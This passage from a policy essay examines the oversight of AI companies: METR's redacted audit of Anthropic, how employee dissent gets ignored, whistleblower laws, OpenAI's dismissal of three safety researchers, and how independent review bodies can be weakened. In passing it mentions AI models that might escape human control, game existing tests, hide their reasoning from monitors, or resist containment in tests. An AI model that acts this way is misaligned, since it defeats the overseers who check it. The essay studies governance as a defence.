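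Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. An audit team could limit the most sensitive material to a few members, who would see it on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarize or analyse data that people shouldn't see directly. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted one.

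These measures help the auditor see the evidence, but everyone else still has to trust the auditor. In November 2026 the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

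Anthropic's stated reason applies less strongly to a parliament than to the public, because MPs don't build AI models. To reduce the risk of a leak, a few committee members or their expert adviser could read the information in a secure room without taking copies. The larger problem is that Anthropic decides what counts as sensitive, and the same details may be dangerous, commercially valuable and embarrassing. METR's right to say what kinds of evidence are missing gives some protection against abuse, but requiring an independent person to approve each redaction would give more.

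Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the OpenAI investigation but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity, has a more basic objection. Cotra thinks talk of auditing is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies may also have trained their models, perhaps unintentionally, to do well on existing tests. Until better methods exist, Cotra argues, other researchers need to see the evidence and debate it.

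In Gujarat, the auditor, the engineering college and the regulator all understood a chimney reading the same way, so the regulator could rely on it without knowing how the auditor reasoned. By contrast, METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. When evidence is this ambiguous, readers need to see it more than they need the auditor's conclusion.

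Anthropic probably can't publish all of that evidence safely, but it doesn't have to rely on one outside team's interpretation. A regulator could choose a second team to examine the same material under the same security rules and write its own estimate before seeing METR's. If the second team also concluded that progress had doubled, outsiders would have good reason to believe it. If it found no acceleration, outsiders would know how much the estimate depended on which team made it.

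## Dissent by employees of AI companies

A company's own researchers see much more than an outside evaluator, who sees only what the company chooses to show. They can also object before a release instead of months after it. But the company pays them and can punish them for objecting. Managers can also listen politely and then ignore the objection, which is milder than punishment and perhaps more effective.

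### The officials who doubted the Vietnam War

James C. Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House until 1966. In his 1968 *Atlantic* essay "How Could Vietnam Happen?", he tried to explain why the many officials who doubted the war had so little effect on it. These officials were free to voice their doubts. George Ball, the State Department's second most senior official, argued against escalation. His colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and asked him from time to time to make his case, but the escalation continued. Thomson supposed that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt good because they had given the opposing view a full hearing.

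Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters, and admitted he enjoyed it when a senior colleague called him his "favorite dove". President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Such a nickname is friendly, but it also means that everyone in the room has discounted the argument before hearing it.

Thomson also described an "effectiveness trap". An official keeps quiet about one decision so that people will listen to him about the next, and he doesn't resign because he would lose his influence. A safety researcher at an AI company can reason the same way. If she objects to this model, she may not be in the meeting about the next one, which will be more dangerous. The same reasoning could apply to every model, in which case she would never object.

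The essay is one insider's recollection. Thomson also acknowledged that things might have got worse faster without Ball, so a domesticated dissenter may have some influence that nobody can see.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Many organizations appoint a devil's advocate. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues had small groups discuss a problem while one person argued for an unpopular position, either because she believed it or because the experimenters had assigned her to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter prompted the others to think of more and better solutions than the devil's advocate did, even when the devil's advocate was known to agree with the position she had been told to defend. Nemeth's team also found signs that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

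These were short discussions among people with no careers at stake, so the results may not carry over to a company deciding on a release. Assigned critics can still help. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies found that groups made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone. An AI company that pays a team to attack its models before release should keep doing so, but shouldn't treat that team as a substitute for employees who think the release is a mistake.

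Part of the discounting is rational. Suppose a share *b* of planned releases are unsafe, and an employee objects to a share *h* of the unsafe ones and a share *f* of the safe ones. When she objects, the chance that the release is unsafe is

*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If 20% of releases are unsafe and an employee objects to 90% of those but only 10% of the safe ones, her objection raises the probability that a release is unsafe from 20% to 69%. If she also objects to 80% of the safe ones, the probability rises only to 22%. An objection from a devil's advocate who objects to every release leaves it at 20%.

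Managers who have decided that an employee always objects will learn almost nothing from her next objection. They may be wrong about her, since a person who objects to every release might work at a company that rushes every release. She can get around her reputation by pointing to something others can check without relying on her judgment, such as a test result or a missing log.

### Leaving and speaking up

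The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gave the standard account of an unhappy member's choices. *Exit* means leaving, and *voice* means staying and trying to change things. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice a chance to work. But voice works better when leaving is a credible threat. If leaving is very easy, the people who care most go first, and the organization loses its best critics.

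Hirschman used Thomson's essay to show how voice can fail. Once colleagues are sure a doubter will never resign, they can predict him and ignore him. Hirschman also noticed that bad decisions can become a reason to stay, because the worse the organization behaves, the more a doubter can believe it needs him inside.

Quiet exits put little pressure on a company. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several people who left OpenAI's safety and alignment work that year, including the head of safety systems and a head of ethics who had stayed less than a year. Outsiders can't tell which of these departures, if any, were protests.

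A company can also remove the people who would have spoken up. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a pattern at large technology companies in which executives at first support a team of internal critics, then lose interest and cut its funding. Some of the staff go public. The company then dissolves the team in a reorganization and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. This is a journalist's generalization from a few cases, including Google's AI ethics team, but it fits the stages of co-optation in community mediation fairly well.

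### Two official channels

The US government has run formal dissent channels for decades. The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors, lets employees formally dispute its technical or policy positions through a procedure for *differing professional opinions*.

| | State Department Dissent Channel | NRC differing professional opinions |
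|---|---|---|
| **Who may file** | The department's American employees, about foreign policy | NRC employees, about the agency's positions |
| **Who must answer** | The Policy Planning Staff, normally within 30 to 60 working days | A senior manager, after a panel of three has reported |
| **Filer's say in the review** | None | Proposes names, one of whom joins the panel |
| **Appeal** | None | To a more senior official |
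| **Protection** | Rules against retaliation and against revealing the filer's name | Rules against retaliation |

The State Department's channel gets dissent to the department's leaders quickly but has seldom had a visible effect. In 2016, 51 diplomats used it to urge military strikes on the Syrian government, and the policy didn't change. In January 2017, about a thousand signed a message against President Trump's travel ban. The White House press secretary replied that they should "either get with the program or they can go". The rules against retaliation remained in force, but anyone considering another message had heard that response.

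Even when dissent appears to succeed, it can be hard to tell whether it changed the decision. On 13 July 2021, 23 officials at the US embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged a faster evacuation. The White House announced evacuation flights for Afghan allies the next day. It must already have been planning them, so the warning may have changed little.

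The NRC's procedure is slower, but it makes it harder for the agency to hear an argument and then ignore it. In the early 1990s an NRC engineer, Joram Hopenfeld, began warning that cracked tubes in steam generators could fail during an accident. About ten years later, in 2001, the agency's independent advisory committee reported that some of his concerns had merit, and staff added the committee's recommendations to their work plan. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the chief resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its operator had properly assessed newly discovered earthquake faults. The agency rejected his argument in 2014, and the plant kept running.

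Neither channel lets the dissenter block a decision, and in both, the institution that made the decision also answers the objection. I think the NRC's channel is the better one for AI companies to copy because it produces a reasoned reply from people the filer helped choose. But a reply that took ten years would come too late for a model due out next week.

### From the 2024 letter to Coxon's resignation

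In 2024 OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. In Hirschman's terms, the agreement let people leave as long as they gave up their voice. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements.

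In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their argument that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risks, and to tolerate open criticism. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organization, and a promise not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

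The former employees clearly won the equity dispute, because they got something OpenAI would have preferred to keep. The request for an independent recipient mattered more for later dissenters, and the cases since then suggest that there still isn't one. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee on the basis of sex, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the decision. They add that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

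Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, warned publicly on 8 September 2026 that AI developers sincerely think the technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed under their own names. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, but the Republican leaders who controlled both chambers gave no sign of treating the issue as urgent. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and said that extreme predictions usually undermine a person's credibility.

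Coxon's colleagues could evidently say things about their employer's technology that would end a career in most industries. A company deserves credit for allowing this freedom, but it is compatible with the domestication of dissent. Thomson's colleagues also spoke freely, and a company can be proud of its worried researchers while it trains the next model on schedule. The freedom matters more if it sometimes changes the schedule, and Anthropic later cited a case in which it had delayed training a model to allow for more security work.

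### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Balesni was seeking agreement from AI companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable so people can monitor it. Wang helped run the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

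The trouble seems to have started with a news article on 1 September about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design made its reasoning harder to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes *Wall Street Journal* reporting, says the security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher who had taken part in METR's investigation, and found that some of the chats used disappearing messages.

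OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with dissent. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the company alleged a breach of trust and said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations but gave no specifics.

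In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny misconduct. They write that they weren't the source of the article and had no reason to be, because it undermined their own work on limiting models that people can't monitor. Korbak says the company told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.

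OpenAI calls its policies clear, but Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". A third party who could read the policies as they stood in August, along with any surviving messages, could probably settle much of the dispute. The use of disappearing messages doesn't settle it, because a person leaking secrets would use them, but so would many people who just like privacy. The feature also destroys evidence that might have cleared an innocent person.

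No court, regulator or independent investigator appears to have ruled on the dispute. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared and why that justified dismissal. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the lawmakers also cited a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

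At about the same time, OpenAI announced that new monitors, run on a replay of the incident, had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. The replay suggests that the two employees had asked for the right thing, but it doesn't prove that better monitoring would have worked in July, because it is easier to build a monitor that catches an attack when engineers already know what the attack looked like.

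The researchers' larger complaint is that the dismissals will frighten other people. They ask OpenAI to keep its promises about outside auditors and to write down how staff may work with safety organizations. Koch (2026) notes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI pledged to work with an independent evaluator. Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living, so this is an advocate's reading. But the warning about fear doesn't depend on who is right about the messages. Employees who can't tell what the three did wrong won't know how to avoid doing the same, so their safest course is to stop talking to outsiders.

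### What employees told reporters in November

By November some employees were taking their doubts to journalists instead. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside both companies. They described unreleased models that were very hard to contain in tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several thought executives were out of touch with the risks.

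OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back even at a cost.

Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these views are among thousands of staff, especially since worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Korbak and colleagues mention a better indication for OpenAI, a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" that 394 employees signed. If that many people will sign their names, there is plenty of dissent at the company, but it may not have a channel where a specific objection gets a specific answer.

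### Protection for a warning about a lawful danger

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that somebody broke the law. That suits fraud much better than AI, where a company may be able to run a dangerous test without breaking any rule. A good way to judge each law is to ask whether it would protect a researcher at a company that has followed every legal requirement, if the researcher warned that the tests on a model due out next week were too rushed to show whether it can evade monitoring.

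| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Not yet law in August 2026 | Reporting tool open since November 2025 |
| **Whom it protects** | Employees responsible for serious safety risks | AI employees; one version adds contractors | People who report through their work, including contractors |
| **Lawful danger** | Only if potentially catastrophic | Yes, if "substantial and specific" | Only if it may also breach EU law |
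| **Outside recipient** | State attorney general or federal authorities | Government bodies | The AI Office |

SB 53 would probably protect our researcher if she reasonably believed the danger was catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues summarize that threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

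These provisions leave large gaps. They don't protect an engineer who notices the same problem but isn't responsible for safety risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes some of this narrowness to late amendments. The catastrophic threshold also suits early warnings poorly. The two OpenAI employees were worried about monitoring, and the break-in that followed caused no deaths. A court could easily find that a concern like theirs didn't meet the threshold, even though a company should want to hear it.

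The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would do best on this test. It would protect someone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if they don't identify a broken law. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades, so an NRC engineer who warns about a reactor is better protected than most people who warn about an AI model. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

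In the EU, people can anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered such reports since August 2026, and they require an employer who punishes someone who made a report to justify the punishment. Because the rules protect reports of breaches, our researcher would have to argue that the hurried tests breached the Act. She might succeed, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a careless test could violate that duty. But if she works in San Francisco under an American contract, she may not be able to use these protections against her employer.

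None of these laws clearly covers talking to a researcher at a nonprofit, which is what OpenAI suspected its researchers of doing. The laws protect reports to governments and managers, but safety staff need to consult outside experts long before they have anything to report to an attorney general.

### Confidentiality

AI companies have secrets worth keeping. The OpenAI investigation took place shortly after the arrest of an employee accused of bugging an executive meeting room, and a company that never investigated leaks would be an easy target for spies. Some secrets also protect the public. If a design makes models better but harder to monitor, a news story about it may encourage other developers to copy the design. This is roughly why the three researchers themselves objected to the leak.

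Confidentiality can protect dissenters as well. When a House committee demanded the Kabul message in 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken at first refused to hand it over, arguing that people would stop writing frankly if they expected Congress to read their messages. The argument is fair, even though he had an obvious interest in keeping an embarrassing document private.

These are reasons to limit who hears a concern and how they store it, but not to let the company be the only one that hears it, because a rule that lets a company hide a weakness from attackers can also let it hide a warning from regulators.

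### A channel with an outside recipient

A better channel would start with a named outside office that has technical staff and a secure place to read documents. Every employment contract would state that giving this office information about a safety concern never breaches confidentiality. Our researcher would then know in advance whom she could talk to, and the company would know that its designs weren't stored on an employee's phone.

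The employee would send her objection to the company and a separate recipient at the same time. The company would have to answer in writing within ten working days, or by the day before the release if that came sooner. The answer would have to address each factual claim in the objection, name the person who made the decision and state what evidence would change it. The recipient couldn't block the release. It would judge only whether the answer addressed the objection. If the answer didn't, the recipient would send both documents to the board and the regulator.

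This might have made a difference before the Hugging Face break-in. It's easier for an executive to tell two worried employees in a meeting that the tests have to move fast than to write that down for an outsider who may reread it after an accident. When members of Congress asked about the incident in August, they could have learned about the warnings without waiting for a newspaper to find them.

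The last part would require the employer to justify dismissal. If the company dismissed someone within, say, two years of an objection, it would have to give written reasons, including the rule they broke and when. It would then have to prove to an independent reviewer, by SB 53's standard of proof, that it would have dismissed them even without the objection. The reviewer could read the confidential evidence and publish only the conclusion. The company could cut off the person's access to its systems immediately, but would have to keep paying them and vesting their equity until the reviewer decided.

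OpenAI would also benefit from a review. If the three researchers did leak its designs, the company can't currently prove it without revealing more about those designs, and many people will keep suspecting retaliation. They would be more likely to believe a reviewer's finding than another post on X.

An employee who expects to lose her job might file an objection to protect herself. The company could respond with records of misconduct from before she filed, and she would still need reasonable grounds for her concern. Most objections will probably turn out to be wrong, or right about something minor, and the company would have to spend time answering them. Having a senior engineer write a few pages is little work for a release that affects millions of people. If two hundred employees raise the same point, the company can give them all one answer.

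Ordinary conversations with outside experts need separate rules, because employees should be able to ask a colleague at a nonprofit about a test without filing a formal objection. The company could list the organizations its staff may talk to, the subjects they may discuss and the apps they may use. It could date each version of the list so that staff can later show they followed the rules in force at the time.

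These protections deal better with dismissal than with what happened to George Ball, who kept his job but was ignored. A company could answer every objection on time, punish nobody and never change a release. But Ball's colleagues only had to hear him out, and some of them might have found it difficult to explain in writing why he was wrong if they had been required to.

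## Who can appoint, fund or abolish the reviewing body

Any reviewing body that did its job, such as an outside office that judged companies' answers to their own employees, would soon annoy somebody powerful. A company or government has six main ways to weaken such a body without rejecting any of its rulings.

### Six controls and the signs they leave

| Control | How an organization can use it | Sign it leaves |
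|---|---|---|
| **Appointment** | Choose agreeable members or leave seats empty | Long vacancies; members with similar ties to the organization |
| **Removal** | Dismiss members or decline to renew their terms | Departures soon after unwelcome findings |
| **Budget** | Hold funding flat while cases pile up | Longer waits and fewer investigations |
| **Staff** | Lend the body its own employees and recall them later | Investigators who go back to work for the managers they investigated |
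| **Information** | Send records late, or only in summary | Rulings that mention missing files |
| **Legal existence** | Rewrite the body's charter or close it | A narrower charter, or an announcement that something better will follow |

Vacancies and budget cuts can have innocent causes, since good candidates are hard to find and governments also cut the budgets of bodies they like. Timing helps to show whether they are meant to weaken the reviewing body, especially if the organization treats its friendlier advisers better. The budget is probably the easiest control to use quietly. Australia's government stopped funding its independent Administrative Review Council just before Robodebt, but the law that created the council stayed in force, so there was no repeal to oppose.

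### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat. The board had shrunk from nine members to six that year. On 17 November, four of the six dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no examples.

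Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought him back. Many also had money at stake, since a planned sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

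Nobody had disputed the board's legal right to dismiss him. But if the employees had left, the directors would have controlled a company with almost no staff. The board also depended on Altman for information. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. And because the directors didn't explain themselves, employees who knew Altman had to decide whether to side with him without being able to check the board's accusation.

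The law firm WilmerHale, which later conducted an independent review, found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, prompted OpenAI's board to dismiss Sam Altman. That finding counts against treating the episode as a safety board losing to investors. The firm also concluded that the board had acted within its authority but hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

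OpenAI's current arrangement gives outsiders a larger role. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Otherwise, the chief executive or a designated alternative decides. Tax law scholar Ellen Aprill, quoted by Stokel-Walker, worries that many foundation directors also sit on the commercial board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which should reduce that pressure on him.

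The company may also try to change the agreement, though it would at least have to ask someone outside the company. One academic quoted by Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI go back to the attorneys general for a modification if its structure gets in the way of selling shares to the public.

### Google's ethics council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. It had chosen all eight members, who were to meet four times that year and give non-binding advice on questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning.

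More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, from the council over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google told Vox that the council couldn't work as intended and that the company was "going back to the drawing board".

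Google was able to create and abolish the council within two weeks without consulting anyone, and members of a replacement would have known that. The council had never met, so Google can't have closed it to escape unwelcome advice. The petitioners had asked Google to replace James, but it closed the whole council. If several organizations had each chosen a member, Google could have referred the petitioners to whichever one had picked James, and the other seven members might have started work.

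### The inspectors general

US inspectors general work inside federal agencies and investigate waste, fraud and abuse there. The president appoints those at the largest agencies, with the Senate's consent, and can remove them. Congress has tried to discourage removals without forbidding them, by requiring the president to give it 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons specific to the case.

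On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities", without first notifying Congress. Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it obvious that the president had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because he could notify Congress and lawfully dismiss them again 30 days later.

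The duty to give reasons therefore did little for the people it was meant to protect. It made the breach easy to prove, which might have mattered if Congress had wanted to respond. Then, in October 2025, the White House budget office withheld money from the council that coordinates inspectors general, and several websites that carried their reports went offline.

An inspector general who expects to lose the job at the next election has a reason to be cautious before it. New presidents still have an argument for choosing their own inspectors general. In 1981, Ronald Reagan dismissed all the ones he had inherited, then rehired some of them.

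Stronger protection against removal may not survive in court, at least for federal bodies. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let the president keep members of two labour boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals, although the law allowed removal only for cause. One of the boards hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. The Court's reasoning concerns the president's constitutional powers, so it doesn't prevent a company from writing the same protection into its charter.

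### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing American companies make before such a sale, describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a single "Class T" share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven.

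The trustees don't review decisions themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee who thought a new model was too dangerous to release would have to persuade the directors or replace them. The board's role in releases is also unclear, since the legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker he hadn't seen an explicit requirement that release decisions go to the board.

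The trust took years to gain a majority on the board and soon lost it. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust could at first elect one of five directors, and its share was to grow in stages. Its appointees became a majority in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, had joined the board. Another trust appointee resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) recorded in early October that the seat was still empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. This may not have been intended, but for about five months the trust lacked the majority it was designed to have.

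The trustees elect their successors for one-year terms in consultation with Anthropic, whose founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". A trustee who annoys the company keeps the seat as long as the other trustees agree, which is better protection than Google's advisers had. But a divided trust can drop its most awkward member when that member's one-year term ends.

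The rules for overriding the trust are harder to establish. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was unpublished in early October.

The October filing changed who holds the votes. A single "Class F" share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Public investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Employees get "Class E" shares, which vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from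 a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

If that is right, the structure guards well against impatient investors but much less well against the company's own leaders. At OpenAI in 2023, founders and staff together defeated a board that had legal authority. Anthropic's employees may be different, since some have publicly criticized how their own industry handles danger. The company's founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which gives them less financial reason to fight the trust but doesn't remove their attachment to their own judgement.

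The founders' share expires once the group that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share never expires. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but regards it as a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the trust's control of the board already exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's requirement for an independent nominating committee, and that the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

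### Protections and what they cost

Suppose a law creates a five-member body to review disputed releases of AI models. To protect *appointment*, the company, its employees, a regulator, a consumer group and the courts could each choose one member, so that none of them could fill the body with allies. But members may act as delegates for whoever chose them, and a party that dislikes the body can leave its seat empty. The law could let the other members fill any seat that stays vacant for 60 days. At Anthropic, that period would have expired by the end of July.

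Members should serve fixed terms that can end early only for cause, meaning proven serious misconduct or incapacity. Terms should also end in different years. If one seat on a five-member body comes up each year, even someone who controlled every appointment would need three years to get a majority. With one-year terms, they could do it in one. The drawback of longer terms is that a lazy or foolish member can stay for up to five years.

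An industry levy protects the reviewing body's budget, but someone still sets the rate and approves the spending. The US nuclear regulator, for example, gets most of its money from fees on the companies it regulates, but Congress decides how much it may spend. Even a small levy could raise a substantial sum. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. If revenue stayed at that level for a year, a 0.05% levy would raise about $34 million from that company alone. A levy on revenue also gives the reviewing body a financial interest in the industry's growth. Charging each large developer a fixed sum, adjusted for inflation, avoids this but is harder on smaller companies. As with auditors, the company under review shouldn't be able to vary the payment according to the result.

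A reviewing body with its own money can hire its own staff. They will know less about the company's systems than engineers borrowed from the company would, and some will leave for AI companies that pay several times as much.

The body needs a statutory right to records, with a deadline and a penalty for missing it. A right in a contract or charter is weaker because the company may be able to amend it. Giving the body access does increase the risk of leaks, since more people can read sensitive material.

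Protecting the body's *legal existence* is hardest, because whoever passed a law can usually repeal it. Requiring published reasons for a closure, then a six-month wait while the body keeps working, would at least prevent it from being closed quietly. Officials can give vague reasons such as "changing priorities", so the law should state that a closure or dismissal without specific reasons has no effect. Under such a rule, Judge Reyes could have treated the inspectors general as still in office, unless a court found that rule unconstitutional too. The reviewing body should also have to publish its reasons, which would have been worth some delay and legal risk at OpenAI in 2023.

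### When the protected body is wrong

A body that nobody can remove may make mistakes for years, or become too friendly with the companies it reviews. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) warns that the mechanisms meant to keep authority accountable can themselves become instruments of capture. OpenAI's employees may have corrected a mistake by pressing for Altman's return, since the WilmerHale review concluded that his conduct hadn't required his removal.

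In the United States, a 1978 law gave investigators of senior officials strong protection. Three judges chose each *independent counsel*, and the attorney general could remove the counsel only for cause. The counsel had no fixed budget or deadline. Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton began in 1994 with a property deal in Arkansas and by 1998 had moved to Clinton's relationship with an intern. Critics in both parties thought that prosecutors with one target and unlimited time would keep looking until they found something.

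As a remedy, Congress had made the independent counsel law expire unless it was renewed. The law lapsed in 1992, returned in 1994 and expired for good in 1999, when Starr himself testified against renewing it. The renewal requirement therefore did end an arrangement that many people had come to think was a mistake. But the decision belonged to politicians whose parties had both recently had a president under investigation. They had both good and selfish reasons to let the law expire, and no one could tell from the vote which reasons had decided it.

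Renewal works better if the people deciding on it are outsiders with nothing to fear from the reviewing body. For the panel that reviews model releases, they might include retired judges, foreign regulators and members of the public chosen by lot. The AI companies could give evidence but not vote.

Frequent reviews endanger a good body even when the judges are honest. Suppose each review has a 10% chance of closing it by mistake. The body then has a 66% chance of lasting twenty years if it is reviewed every five years, but only 35% if it is reviewed every two. Reviews should therefore be several years apart, and the body should continue unless, say, two thirds of the outsiders vote to close or reform it.

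Capture is harder to detect in a renewal review than error. Companies will praise a body that has become lenient with them, while the people it failed are scattered and may never have heard of the review. The outsiders would need to read a random sample of closed cases and talk to people who lost. They should also be able to replace the members without closing the body. Otherwise, a company could help weaken the body and then argue that it should be closed.

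The dispute at OpenAI lasted four days, so a review held every five years couldn't have settled it. The board could have asked outsiders for an urgent ruling and published its evidence in the meantime, but employees with an offer from Microsoft might not have waited for the ruling.

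## Pressure from outside the channel

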